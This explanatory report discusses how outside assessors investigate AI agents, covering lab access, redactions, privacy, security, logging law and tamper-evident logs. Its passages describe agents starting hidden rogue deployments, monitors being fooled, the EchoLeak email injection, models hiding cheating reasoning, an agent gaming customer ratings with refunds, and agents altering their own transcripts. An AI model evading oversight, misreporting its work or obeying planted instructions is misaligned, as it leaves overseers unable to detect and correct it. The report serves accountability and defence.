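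In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, with unedited chains of thought, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR studied whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR reported in its *Progress Report* (2026) that agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small rogue deployment, but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation by the company.

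Part of that assessment depended on information that black-box tests could not have supplied. The companies told METR enough about their models' architecture to establish that none of the most capable ones could carry out long chains of reasoning without writing them down, which gave METR reason to expect that monitoring the written reasoning would work. A METR researcher also spent three weeks inside Anthropic, acting in place of a misbehaving model, and disabled or fooled the company's monitoring software with modest effort. METR adds that the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also read the researcher's notes, as they would read a model's chain of thought.

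METR's agreement on the Claude incidents initially runs for eight weeks, and both sides must agree to any extension. Anthropic says it intends to allow as much time as METR considers necessary. METR does not appear to have published its findings. Its list of updates in late November 2026 included no report on these incidents, but the list also omits some of its largest projects. METR did publish a report on Anthropic on 5 November, but The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes that report as separate from METR's investigation of the hacking incidents.

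METR's November report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Over about 11 weeks, METR saw internal data and interviewed staff. It concluded that Anthropic's models were improving roughly twice as fast as a year earlier.

Anthropic meanwhile announced a longer-lasting arrangement for its top tier of access. Six METR researchers now have company laptops, office space and internal tools similar to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or details of model architecture. The lack of architecture details could matter, because METR's earlier conclusion about monitoring depended heavily on them. Without customer data, even an assessor with this access could not read the email that the shop's agent sent on day eleven.

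The terms of publication have varied even within Anthropic's dealings with METR in one autumn:

| METR's work on Anthropic | What METR could use | Anthropic's control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| Review of the misalignment section of a risk report, October 2026 | The internal version of the report only | Could veto or redact; did neither |
| Assessment of research acceleration, November 2026 | Extensive internal data and staff interviews | Could redact non-public information; removed most of the key evidence |
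| Employee-like access, from October 2026 | Internal tools and conversations with staff, apart from the three excluded categories | No veto; can demand redactions in narrow categories, which METR may criticise |

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote the review in the first row. Their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* describes itself as relatively lightweight, and they had agreed on its terms before Anthropic announced the new arrangement. "METR reviewed Anthropic" can therefore mean that METR read one document or that it spent months working inside the company.

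### Trade secrets

Developers object that assessors might reveal how the models are built. Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR had found most informative about the acceleration of research. METR was free to state its main conclusions about risk and to disclose that the redactions existed, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's co-founders, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risks that concerned METR. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check.

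The objection is reasonable, but the redactions in this case removed a lot of evidence. METR reported that much of it had several plausible interpretations. Other experts might interpret it differently, but they can't see it. Ajeya Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) for publishing as much of the underlying evidence as possible. Cotra says this would let companies learn from each other's safety practices, independent scientists join the discussion, and readers judge whether the evaluators had done good work. If evaluators published only their verdicts, a developer could more easily get away with hiring a friendly evaluator. Cotra accepts that some redaction is unavoidable, and notes that METR's Hugging Face report did not include the prompts or code used in the analysis.

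Working on the developer's premises is another way to protect secrets, since assessors can see sensitive material without taking copies away. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting only part of an audit team see certain information, on site and under a strict confidentiality agreement. They also suggest having an AI system summarise material that is too sensitive to share. Relying on a summary seems riskier in an investigation of an AI system, because it could omit an important detail and the assessor would have no way to notice.

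Trade secrets are a weaker reason for withholding the records of a single run. A transcript of a refund dispute would reveal little about how the developer trained the model. It might reveal the platform's prompts or the model's full chain of thought, but the investigator can read those under a confidentiality agreement and publish only the messages in dispute.

### User privacy

A month of the shop's transcripts would contain names, addresses and complaints from thousands of people who never agreed to an investigation. The customer can give permission for her own emails, which might be enough to settle her case but not to find out how common such promises are.

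The developer or deployer can remove identifying details from a sample, as OpenAI did in its simulations of deployment, or set up a secure query system. The investigator submits a search, such as one for promised refunds above the limit, and the system runs it on the company's computers and returns only a count. Even counts can reveal private information. If one query finds 41 angry complaints in March and another finds 40 after excluding a single customer, that customer wrote one of them. The operator can prevent this by adding small random errors to the counts or by refusing queries about very small groups.

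An investigator who can't read any of the emails may also never discover that the count is wrong, for example because the search software missed promises phrased in an unusual way. It would help to let a few people bound by confidentiality read a random sample of the emails and check how the software classified them.

### Security

Outside access also gives attackers new places to steal information from. In August 2026, METR (2026) published an unusually detailed account of two security failures of its own.

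In March, a METR researcher was running AI agents through a web application on a personal cloud server. AI had written much of the application's code, which contained a fault that switched off the login check without warning. The application was open to the internet for several days. An attacker found it and asked one of the agents for its API key, the password that gives a program access to a model. Over three weeks, the attacker used about $600,000 worth of credits. METR was slow to notice because its own tests use so much computing power, and because the developer had supplied the credits for free, so no bill arrived.

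The second failure was a bug in METR's public website for viewing transcripts. In May, the bug made it possible to query unpublished data, including some sensitive model outputs that were in the database by accident. METR took the site's query function offline after learning that hackers were targeting the organisation, but restored it a few days later without noticing the bug. An independent security researcher later reported it. The hackers had probed the query function in passing, but METR found no sign that they had discovered the bug or seen any non-public data.

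The damage was limited, and METR was not careless by the standards of a small research organisation. It already classified its data by sensitivity and kept the most sensitive data behind internal barriers. METR (2026) had explained in February that its staff use codenames for unreleased models, and that only the researchers directly involved know which developer they are working with. But the May incident showed that a simple sorting error can leave sensitive data outside such barriers. An assessor that works with several developers is also a more attractive target than its size suggests, because one break-in could expose secrets from all of them.

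These failures are a better argument for giving assessors access on the developer's own systems, as Anthropic now does, than for giving them less access. A copy that never leaves the developer's computers can't leak from the assessors'. But the developer may be able to see what the assessors search for, and could switch off their access during a disagreement.

### Who chooses, who redacts and who pays

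Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) requires evaluators to be independent; for example, they should hold no shares in the company they assess. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that the company compares its arrangement with evaluators to banking supervision, in which regulators place resident examiners inside the largest banks. The comparison flatters the arrangement, because a bank can't choose its regulator or decide which records the examiners may see. CNA reports that Anthropic and OpenAI choose who reviews them and had both sought considerable control over what reviewers could publish.

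METR does not accept payment for its assessments and relies on donations, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. This removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but developers also give METR model access and free credits, which it uses for its other research too. The theft in March gives some idea of their value. An assessor that offended a developer could lose access and credits that it would struggle to buy.

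METR has nonetheless disagreed with Anthropic in public. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of July 2026 was low, but thought it plausible that the models had crossed the company's early warning threshold. In May, METR (2026) also made some of a developer's influence on its reviews visible by publishing both the original and updated versions of an earlier review, with an appendix describing the differences.

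Brundage and colleagues want safeguards that rely less on the character of individual organisations. Auditors would disclose their financial relationships, and contract terms would be standard so that a company can't shop around for a lenient auditor. Brundage and colleagues also want a waiting period for people who move between auditing and the industry, and new ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit.

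Such rules will have limited effect while there are few qualified assessors. METR raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, but its chief executive, Beth Barnes, said it was struggling to hire enough researchers, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*. If only a handful of organisations can do the work, developers have little choice of assessor and the public gets few second opinions.

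### What the law requires

Most of the access described so far is voluntary. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators, is also voluntary. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* names Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI as signatories.

The European Union's AI Act gives the European Commission stronger powers. Under Article 91, the Commission can require the provider of a general-purpose model to hand over documentation and any further information needed to check compliance. Under Article 92, its AI Office can evaluate the model itself if that information is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks, meaning large-scale risks from the most capable models. The Commission can appoint independent experts for this work and request access through an API or other technical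 means, including source code. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to enforce these powers with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. METR can't use these powers on its own initiative. Because they apply to the model, they would not normally cover the shop's system prompt or memory file.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers may sign to help show that they comply with the Act, is more specific about outsiders. Signatories promise to have qualified independent evaluators test models that pose systemic risks. They also promise to give such evaluators free access, after release, to the model's most capable version, the version with the fewest safeguards, and the chains of thought. A developer can skip the independent tests if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if the developer looked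 for a qualified evaluator and found none. The second exception could be important because assessors are scarce.

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and to state how far third-party evaluators took part in assessing a new model. A developer can comply by stating that no outsider took part. Developers must also report serious safety incidents to the state. The law protects certain employees who report serious dangers to the authorities or within the company, but it does not give them a general right to speak to a private assessor. New York's RAISE Act, which the state amended to follow California's law more closely, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will require developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours, but it doesn't require them to give outside assessors access either.

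Unlike METR, the furniture shop's customer has a legal right to request records from the shop. Under Article 15 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, she can get a copy of the personal data it holds about her, normally within a month and free of charge. That should include the agent's emails to her and any notes about her in the agent's memory file, if the shop still has them.

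## What should be recorded and documented, and for how long?

A right to see records is useful only if someone kept them. A second hypothetical mistake at the furniture shop shows what an agent's records need to contain. On day 12, the agent refunds 180 euros for a table that the customer received 41 days earlier, although the shop accepts returns for only 30 days. The accountant notices on day 33, and the shop asks an outside assessor to find out why the agent gave the refund.

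### One wrong refund, field by field

The simplest log has one line per action, such as "order 4471, refund, 180 euros". From that line, the assessor can conclude that the money left the shop's account and that the amount was below the 200-euro limit. She can't yet tell whether the agent or an employee issued the refund, or whether it broke any rule.

The log records the time as 14:07 on day 12. She can compare the refund with other dated records, such as the delivery receipt, and confirm that the return was 11 days late. She can also ignore later events, such as a change to the shop's returns policy on day 20.

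**Instance identifier.** The shop runs a second copy of the agent for its French customers, and both copies use the same payment account. The identifier shows that the French copy paid the refund. It also lets her find everything else that copy did, including refunds for seven late returns. The other copy has refunded none. If the two copies handled similar numbers of late requests and were equally prone to the mistake, the same copy would make all seven refunds only about once in 64 times (2 × 0.5⁷). The cause is probably a difference between the copies.

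Both copies used the same model version and system prompt throughout, so neither a model update nor a prompt edit can explain the difference between them. The shared prompt may still have contributed to the mistake.

The model's context at 14:06 included the 30-day rule, the customer's email, the order record and a line from the memory file: "Sale orders: returns accepted for 60 days." The agent therefore had both the rule and an exception to it, so compaction had not removed the rule. The log can store changes to the context instead of a full copy at every step. If those changes include deletions and the summaries written during compaction, the assessor can rebuild the context at any moment.

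**Memory reads and writes.** A customer could have planted that exception in an email to get late refunds. The record of memory writes shows that the agent saved the note on day 8, after the shop's manager wrote to the French copy about the winter sale. The note was accurate, but only one copy had it. The record of reads shows that the scaffold loaded the note in all seven cases.

The log should include each tool call with its full result. Order 4471, for example, was not a sale order, and the database's reply to the agent's lookup included the field "sale: no". But the scaffold cut off the reply after the first 20 fields, so the model never received that one. The assessor can discover this only by comparing the full result with the text the model received.

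In its chain of thought, the model wrote that the order was probably part of the sale because the customer had ordered in January. This suggests that the model guessed, rather than misreading the exception as applying to every order. Like any chain of thought, this is weaker evidence than the tool record.

The shop requires an employee to approve any refund outside the 30 days. The record names the employee and shows that he approved this refund four seconds after the request appeared. It also shows that his screen displayed only the amount and the reason "winter sale, 60 days", so he could not have spotted the mistake from what he saw. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns that companies often offer an organisational chart as proof of human oversight. It calls instead for a named reviewer with the authority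 to decide, the conditions that trigger a review, an escalation route and a record of what happens when the system behaves abnormally.

The assessor now has three contributing causes: a shortened tool reply, a guess and an uninformative approval screen. She could test how much the shortened reply mattered by restarting the same model version from the saved context 50 times with the missing field restored and 50 times without it. If the model requested the refund in 2 of the runs with the field and 44 of the runs without it, restoring the field would prevent most such mistakes. The log must also contain the sampling settings, such as the temperature, for this test.

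### System, contextual and cognitive causes

The assessor could have missed one of these causes if she had stopped at the first plausible explanation. Ezell and colleagues offer a checklist for avoiding this, adapted from accident investigation. It draws in particular on an aviation scheme that traces a pilot's error back to the conditions, supervision and organisation behind it.

The framework by Ezell and colleagues has three categories. System factors are choices in development and design that stay the same wherever the agent works. Contextual factors are the conditions of the particular task, including the tools and information available. Cognitive errors are faults in how the agent observes its inputs, understands them, decides or acts. Ezell and colleagues use "cognitive" to describe visible faults in the agent's outputs, without assuming that agents think as people do.

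| Category | Possible sources | In the refund case | Records needed to test it |
|---|---|---|---|
| System | Training data and feedback, learning methods, system prompt, scaffold | The scaffold cut off the database's reply | System prompts, scaffold logs, documentation, change logs |
| Contextual | Task definition, tools, information | Only one copy had the note, and it couldn't see whether the order was in the sale | User messages, outside information, tool versions, tool states and errors |
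| Cognitive | Observation, understanding, decision-making, action | The model inferred a sale order from the date alone | Chain of thought, outputs and actions |

The chain of thought, the model's outputs and basic data such as times and identifiers help with all three categories. The categories overlap. For example, the cut-off reply is a fault in the system that also left the model without information it needed. Ezell and colleagues advise using whichever description points to a useful repair.

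The hurried approval does not fit well anywhere in the table. The aviation scheme has a level for unsafe supervision, and a similar level is probably worth adding for agents whose actions people are supposed to check.

EchoLeak, a flaw that security researchers found in Microsoft 365 Copilot in 2025, shows why the categories need different records. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions that made Copilot, an office assistant, reveal confidential data without the user doing anything. The researchers reported the flaw and Microsoft fixed it. Public information shows that the scaffold filtered out neither the malicious email nor the harmful output. But as Ezell and colleagues point out, it does not show whether the model failed to recognise the hidden text as an attack or recognised it and obeyed anyway. Training the model to spot attacks better would help in the first case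 but might not in the second. Investigators would need the chain of thought to tell the two cases apart, and the change log to judge whether Microsoft's fix was adequate.

Ezell and colleagues distinguish what belongs in an incident report from what a company should keep in case an investigator asks for it. The report should include the exact model and system version, settings such as the temperature and random seed, a description of each tool and its version, and a redacted log. If a tool's instructions are on a public web page, the report should link to an archived copy from the time of the incident, since the live page may have changed.

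The company should keep complete logs of every component, timestamped and labelled with anonymised user and session identifiers. For tools, Ezell and colleagues also want a record of how the agent gained access, any errors, and the tool's state before, during and after use, such as the contents of a shopping cart. Ordinary logs can miss this information. For example, a browsing agent's log may consist of screenshots of web pages, which would not show that somebody had agreed to a website's data collection in an earlier session.

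### Identifiers for instances

The instance identifier did a lot of work in the refund case, but existing identifiers would often fail to provide it. An API key identifies a user or device to one service, and a user account combines the activities of all the agents that use it. Chan and colleagues therefore propose an identifier in two parts:

*system_identifier:instance_identifier*

The first part is the same for every copy of a product, and the second is unique to each copy. The shop's French copy might be identified as *refund-agent-7:fr-01*. If the shop switched to another underlying model, the first part would change.

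The deployer would link the identifier to other information, such as the system card and a list of past incidents, and record how instances descend from one another. Chan and colleagues suggest that a saved instance keep its identifier when a user reloads it, because its earlier incidents are still relevant. Each branch that starts from a regenerated answer would get its own identifier and a link to the original, as a duplicated agent would. An instance assembled from several others would also get a new identifier with links to its parts, and a fine-tuned system would get a new system identifier linked to the old one.

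These links would help most when agents create other agents. Chan and colleagues describe an agent that starts several sub-agents, perhaps with different companies, and has each make fraudulent phone calls. If the telephone company stores each sub-agent's identifier with its calls, the police can follow the links to the original agent and, with the deployer's help, to the person who started it. The police might find that person anyway by tracing internet addresses, so the identifiers would mainly save time.

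An agent with a growing memory can also change its behavior while keeping the same identifier, as the French copy did after the manager's email. Chan and colleagues mention in a footnote that an identifier could refer to an instance between two points in time. A simpler solution is to combine the identifier with the time and the version of the memory file.

The scheme also has problems. A user can paste one instance's history into a new one without the deployer seeing a link between them. People who run agents on their own computers may have no deployer to issue an identifier. An attacker could attach somebody else's identifier to an agent, so Chan and colleagues advise against treating identifiers as conclusive evidence. A permanent identifier also makes it possible to track a person's assistant across services, as cookies do on websites. Chan and colleagues recommend limited trials where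 agents move large sums or contact people. They would still let agents without identifiers use services, perhaps with tighter limits.

### Documents that follow a system over time

In addition to logs of what an instance did, there should be records of what people did to the system. System cards can quickly become outdated, as earlier sections showed. Chan and colleagues give another example from April 2024, by which time OpenAI had released several new versions of GPT-4 but had not updated its system card since the first release.

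A change log is the most basic remedy. Ezell and colleagues ask developers to record the data, feedback and learning methods used for each new model version, along with changes to the scaffold and other components. Knowing how a model was trained can also change how an assessor interprets a transcript. In a 2025 experiment that Ezell and colleagues describe, OpenAI researchers penalised a model whenever it reasoned about cheating in its chain of thought, and strong pressure could lead the model to hide that reasoning and keep cheating. An assessor who reads a harmless-looking chain of thought should therefore find out whether the developer trained the model this way.

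The deployer needs a similar record for prompts, permissions and memory. For every edit, it should include the old text, the new text, the time, the person or program responsible, and preferably the reason. Programmers already track code this way with version-control software, and the shop could use the same kind of software for its system prompt. The record should distinguish edits by people from edits by the agent. Scott Shambaugh could not tell whether MJ Rathbun or its owner had written a crucial line in the agent's personality file, and a list of edits with their authors would have shown which of them wrote it.

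An incident register brings together mistakes that look unrelated when different employees handle them. If the shop had recorded each late refund with the instance identifier and software versions, somebody might have seen the pattern after the second or third. Public registers, such as the AI Incident Database, can't do this for a particular system because they rely on news stories and voluntary reports. Ezell and colleagues note that one such database attributed a chatbot's offensive remarks about minorities to "distributional bias", meaning unrepresentative training data. Without the training records, nobody could check more specific explanations, such as poor instructions to the people who rated its answers.

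*Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2022) proposes a document that states what a system optimises, why its designers chose that goal and the learning method, what they expect to happen, and what evidence would prove them wrong. The designers update this Reward Report as they see how the system behaves in use. The idea comes from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, but Gilbert and colleagues apply it to any system that its developers repeatedly adjust with new data. One of their worked examples is Meta's chatbot BlenderBot 3.

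They argue that a new model card for every version would not be enough. A model card describes the model but not the designers' assumptions, so a reader can't tell when events have disproved them. It also misses feedback, in which the system changes its surroundings and then learns from the changed surroundings. The simulated customer-service agent described earlier, which learned to grant refunds because they earned good ratings, is a small example. A Reward Report for it might have stated that the designers used ratings as a measure of good service and would reconsider if refunds rose along with ratings, which would have given somebody a reason to watch the refunds.

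*Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (2022), a companion paper on policy, suggests that a series of such reports could give regulators a record of design decisions they currently can't see. That record would not include individual cases, so the assessor of order 4471 would still need the logs.

### The cost of storage

Ezell and colleagues list storage costs among the reasons why companies delete logs early. For text, the costs are small. Suppose a company runs 1,000 instances, each of which reads and writes 2 million new tokens a day. A token of English text takes up about four bytes, so the daily total is

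1,000 × 2,000,000 × 4 bytes = 8 billion bytes, or about 8 GB

Six months of this comes to about 1.5 terabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Cloud storage costs roughly two US cents per gigabyte per month, so storing it would cost about $30 a month, and less with compression. At the same rate, a developer that handled 100 trillion tokens a day and kept them for thirty days would pay about $240,000 a month, a minor expense at that scale.

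If each instance calls the model 2,000 times a day with an average context of 100,000 tokens, and the company stores the whole context every time, the total rises a hundredfold to 800 GB a day, so it is better to record only the changes. Storing the model's internal activity takes even more space. For a model with 80 layers and 8,192 numbers per layer, at two bytes per number, one set of activations takes 1.3 megabytes per token. The 1,000 instances would produce about 2.6 petabytes a day. A company can therefore keep all the text but should save internal activity only for selected moments, or recompute it later from the text and the exact weights.

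### Privacy and deletion

Privacy is a better reason for deleting logs, because customers' emails can include private details, such as a medical reason for returning a chair. EU data protection law forbids companies from keeping personal data longer than they need it for a specified purpose. A large store of old conversations is also attractive to thieves, and the company may have to hand it over in unrelated lawsuits.

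Many developers therefore delete records by default. In May 2025, according to Ezell and colleagues, Anthropic normally kept business customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days, or for up to two years if it detected a violation of its usage policies. Under a 30-day rule, the developer would delete its record of the wrong refund on day 42, nine days after the accountant noticed. Nine days is enough only if somebody immediately asks the developer to preserve the record. A customer who checks her bank statement once a month could easily miss the deadline.

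OpenAI and Anthropic also had agreements with approved customers under which they stored nothing by default. The deployer or its platform can still keep a copy under such an agreement, since the scaffold handles every input and output. But they can't keep what the developer never sends them. Many products show only a summary of the chain of thought or hide it altogether, partly to stop competitors from training on it. If the shop's developer hides the chain of thought and stores nothing, no record of it remains once the model has answered. The developer could instead send the full text encrypted for the deployer to keep. The deployer couldn't read it, but after an incident an investigator could ask the developer to decrypt it.

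Ezell and colleagues recommend that companies keep complete logs for an initial period and extend it when a case needs investigation. They also recommend a longer initial period where mistakes are more likely or more serious, such as when an agent gives financial advice or can buy things with a user's account. The shop's agent would need the longer period because it pays out money.

### Summaries that protect privacy

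A company can also keep less revealing versions of its logs after it deletes the originals. One method replaces names and addresses with codes, so that "customer 812" refers to the same person throughout. This preserves the order of events and most of the reasons for them, but it can hide reasons that depend on the names themselves. For example, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company because the company's name nearly matched that of a fictional target. A log with codes in place of names would have hidden the resemblance.

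In another method, a language model writes a short description of each conversation, without personal details. Software then groups similar descriptions, and staff see only the larger groups and their sizes. This helps staff learn what people use an agent for. But with a minimum of 50 people per group, the seven late refunds would be hidden in a large group called "returns and refunds", and nobody could check what the French copy's memory contained. The language model may also omit important details, as it can during compaction.

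A random sample has the same weakness when someone investigates a single case. If the shop kept a random 1% of its full transcripts, it could estimate how often common mistakes happen, but there would be a 99% chance that it had deleted the transcript for order 4471.

A reasonable compromise would be to keep the full text for some months and a reduced record for several years. The reduced record would contain times, identifiers, software versions, tool names, amounts and approvals, but no messages. After the full text was deleted, an assessor could still establish that the French copy had paid seven late refunds under a certain prompt, but not why.

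### Records in different hands

Even when every record exists, no single company may have all of them. In the refund case they would be divided roughly like this:

| Records | Who has them | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Emails, approvals, edits to the system prompt | The shop | Staff overwrote the old prompt |
| Scaffold logs, past versions of the memory file | The platform company | It kept only the latest memory file |
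| Model inputs and outputs, full chain of thought | The model developer | It deleted them after 30 days or never stored them |
| Complete database replies, payment records | The firms that run the tools | Their records don't show which agent made the request |

The assessor must also match the records to each other. This can be difficult because the payment company may use a different time zone and its own transaction numbers, and several refunds could have the same amount. Chan and colleagues suggest sending the instance identifier with every request to an outside service. If the payment company stores it, the assessor can use it to find the right transaction. A separate number for each request would be better, because one instance may pay two similar refunds within a minute.

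The shop could settle much of this before anything goes wrong by signing contracts that require each supplier to store the identifier, keep logs for an agreed time and preserve them on request. But a small shop has little bargaining power with a large model developer and would probably have to accept the standard terms.

### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act contains the most detailed legal duties on logging, but they do not apply yet. They cover high-risk systems, which are either used for sensitive purposes listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring, or part of regulated products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices. An amendment in July 2026 postponed most of the duties to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems.

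| Article | Who must comply | Duty | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider, the company that supplies the system | Build the system so that it can log events automatically | The system's lifetime |
| 19 | Provider | Keep the logs under its control | As long as the system's purpose requires, and at least six months |
| 26 | Deployer | Monitor the system, report serious incidents and keep the logs under its control | As long as the system's purpose requires, and at least six months |
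| 72 | Provider | Collect and analyse data on the system's performance in use | The system's lifetime |

The postponed dates apply to Articles 12, 19 and 26. The amendment did not postpone the chapter containing Article 72, but that article concerns only high-risk systems, and the rules defining those start in December 2027 at the earliest, so it will probably have little practical effect before then. The European Commission's *Article 72*, in its online guide to the Act, says the Commission must publish guidance and a template for providers' monitoring plans by 2 September 2027.

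Article 12 of the EU AI Act states what logs are for but mostly leaves their contents open. Logs must help identify risks and substantial modifications, and support monitoring by the provider and the deployer. The article lists specific fields only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in public places. Those logs must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, the input that produced a match, and who verified the result. The article doesn't mention prompts, memory or the chain of thought. A provider could try to comply with a log containing little more than the single line about order 4471, although a regulator might object that such a log can't reveal risks.

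The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to keep logs for at least six months, but other laws, especially on data protection, can change that period. The requirement applies only "to the extent such logs are under their control", so a deployer that never receives the chain of thought has no duty to keep it. Article 25 partly closes this gap by requiring the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs. Article 18 requires providers to keep technical documentation for ten years, so it may long outlast the logs.

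If a high-risk system is already in use when these duties begin, they apply only once its design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed. An agent can change a great deal through its memory while its design stays the same, and it is unclear whether that would ever count as a significant design change.

The amendment also lets the EU's AI Office order a company to keep data and documents that the office considers necessary for checking compliance, which could preserve evidence in individual cases. This power applies mainly to systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, and to systems built into very large online platforms and search engines. A company's own chatbot could fall under it, but the shop's agent would not, because the model and the platform come from unrelated companies.

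The shop's agent is almost certainly not high-risk either, so the AI Act does not require anyone to log its actions. Bookkeeping rules require the shop to keep its payment records for years, including the record of the 180 euros it paid, but not the records that would explain that payment.

### The state of the standards

Technical standards may fill in what Article 12 leaves open. ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard described on ISO's page *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging*, sets out common requirements for logging and a model for organising the information. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported on 5 June that the standard had just reached its final draft. ISO then listed it as under publication, with up to seven weeks of production work left, so it was due in summer 2026 if nothing delayed it.

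An international standard gives companies a legal benefit under the AI Act only if the European standards bodies adopt it and the Commission lists it in the EU's Official Journal. Companies that follow it are then presumed to meet the requirements it covers. CEN-CENELEC's *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* (2025), the entry for the European version, gave June 2027 as the planned publication date. The same bodies are preparing a separate European standard on logging, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), and sent a draft to their members for comment in May 2026. If either is late, companies may have only a few months to adapt their logs before the duties for Annex III systems begin.

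## How can an assessor tell whether the records are complete and true?

The assessor of the 180-euro refund relied on logs that the platform company's own software wrote and stored. Before she blames anyone, she needs to know whether entries are missing, whether anyone has changed an entry, whether the entries match what the agent's tools did, and whether the model's written reasoning reflects what led it to act. A log can pass one of these checks and fail another. For example, a log that nobody has changed may have left out half the refunds from the start.

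### Detecting changed entries

A hash function turns a text of any length into a short fingerprint, called a hash. The widely used function SHA-256 always produces 256 bits. Changing one letter of the text gives a completely different result, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same hash. In a hash chain, each entry's hash also depends on the hash of the entry before it:

*hᵢ* = *H*(*hᵢ₋₁*, record*ᵢ*)

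*H* is the hash function, record*ᵢ* is the *i*-th entry in the log, and *h₀* is an agreed starting value.

A toy hash function can be calculated by hand. It adds the previous hash to the refund amount, squares the sum and keeps the last four digits. Suppose the starting value is 1234 and the agent pays refunds of 40, 180 and 25 euros. The first hash is 3076, the last four digits of (1234 + 40)² = 1,623,076. The log stores each hash next to its entry. Later, somebody changes the 180 to 80.

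| Entry | Original amount | Stored hash | Amount after the change | Hash the assessor recomputes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 3076 | 40 | 3076 |
| 2 | 180 | 1536 | 80 | 0336 |
| 3 | 25 | 6721 | 25 | 0321 |

When the assessor recomputes the chain, entry 2 gives 0336 instead of the stored 1536, so she knows the entry has changed. If the culprit also replaces the stored 1536 with 0336, the mismatch moves to entry 3. The toy function is insecure because a refund of 3,668 euros would also give 1536. With SHA-256, the culprit could not find a substitute that gives the same hash.

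*aiAuthZ* (2026), a system that controls what agents may do, also includes a sequence number in each hash, so its checker can tell a missing entry from an altered one. The hashes cover fingerprints of the sensitive text instead of the text itself, so the shop could delete a customer's medical details after six months and still verify the chain.

But whoever controls the whole log can recompute every hash after the change. The stored hashes would then be 3076, 0336 and 0321, and the assessor would find nothing wrong. A secret key makes this harder. *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (2026) mixed a key into every hash, then tampered with short logs in five ways, 100 times each. The check caught all 500 attempts, because the simulated attacker did not have the key.

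A digital signature works similarly, except that one key creates the signature and a different, public key verifies it, so the assessor can check entries without being able to forge them. The signing key should belong to a component the agent cannot reach, such as the program that carries out refunds. This protects the log from the agent, but the company that owns the key could still rewrite the log and sign it again.

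To rule that out, somebody outside the company must hold the latest hash. A timestamping service can sign the hash together with the current time, or the company can publish it. If the platform company had published 6721 on day 12, an assessor could tell that a chain ending in 0321 had been rewritten. *BioFirewall* (2026) recommends also storing the number of entries externally, because the beginning of a valid chain is itself a valid chain. Without the count or the latest hash, an assessor couldn't tell a log with its end cut off from a complete one.

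These methods are old. *NovaFabric* (2026), which applies them to agents, traces linked hashes to work that Stuart Haber and Scott Stornetta published in 1991. Public logs of website certificates now use a related structure.

*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) measures what each layer of protection adds to an agent's log, using a log of 10,000 simulated events that was tampered with at ten positions. A plain hash chain caught nine of the ten edits but missed the one in the last entry, because no later hash depended on it. Sealing the entries in batches of 100 caught that edit too. Neither method detected a forked log, where the operator shows different histories to different people, but publishing a hash for each batch did.

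The full system built by Bindschaedler and colleagues took about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event, which is negligible for an agent that waits seconds for a model to respond. They estimate that publishing the hashes for 100,000 events would cost $6,885 on the main Ethereum blockchain but only $2.30 on a cheaper network built on top of it. They accept that a timestamping service may be cheaper and simpler if the parties agree beforehand whom to trust. The operator can rewrite a batch until its hash is public, so an agent that logs few events should publish every few minutes instead of waiting for 100 events.

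### Missing and false entries

A chain protects an entry only after the software writes it. It can't reveal an event the software never recorded or an entry that was false when written.

In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) added a hash chain to the log of aider, a programming agent, and then made the scaffold falsify the log as it ran. In 14 runs the scaffold left out a reply from the model, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never written. The hash chain passed verification in all 28 runs. The researchers also examined sixteen agent frameworks, and none kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it.

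Records can also be incomplete by accident. Logs from SWE-agent, another programming agent, were missing tool calls in 19 of 28 runs. When the model sent several calls in one reply, the scaffold rejected the reply and prompted the model to send a single call, but saved neither the reply nor the rejection. Agents have also altered parts of their own transcripts. METR found both gaps and altered entries when it investigated the Hugging Face break-in.

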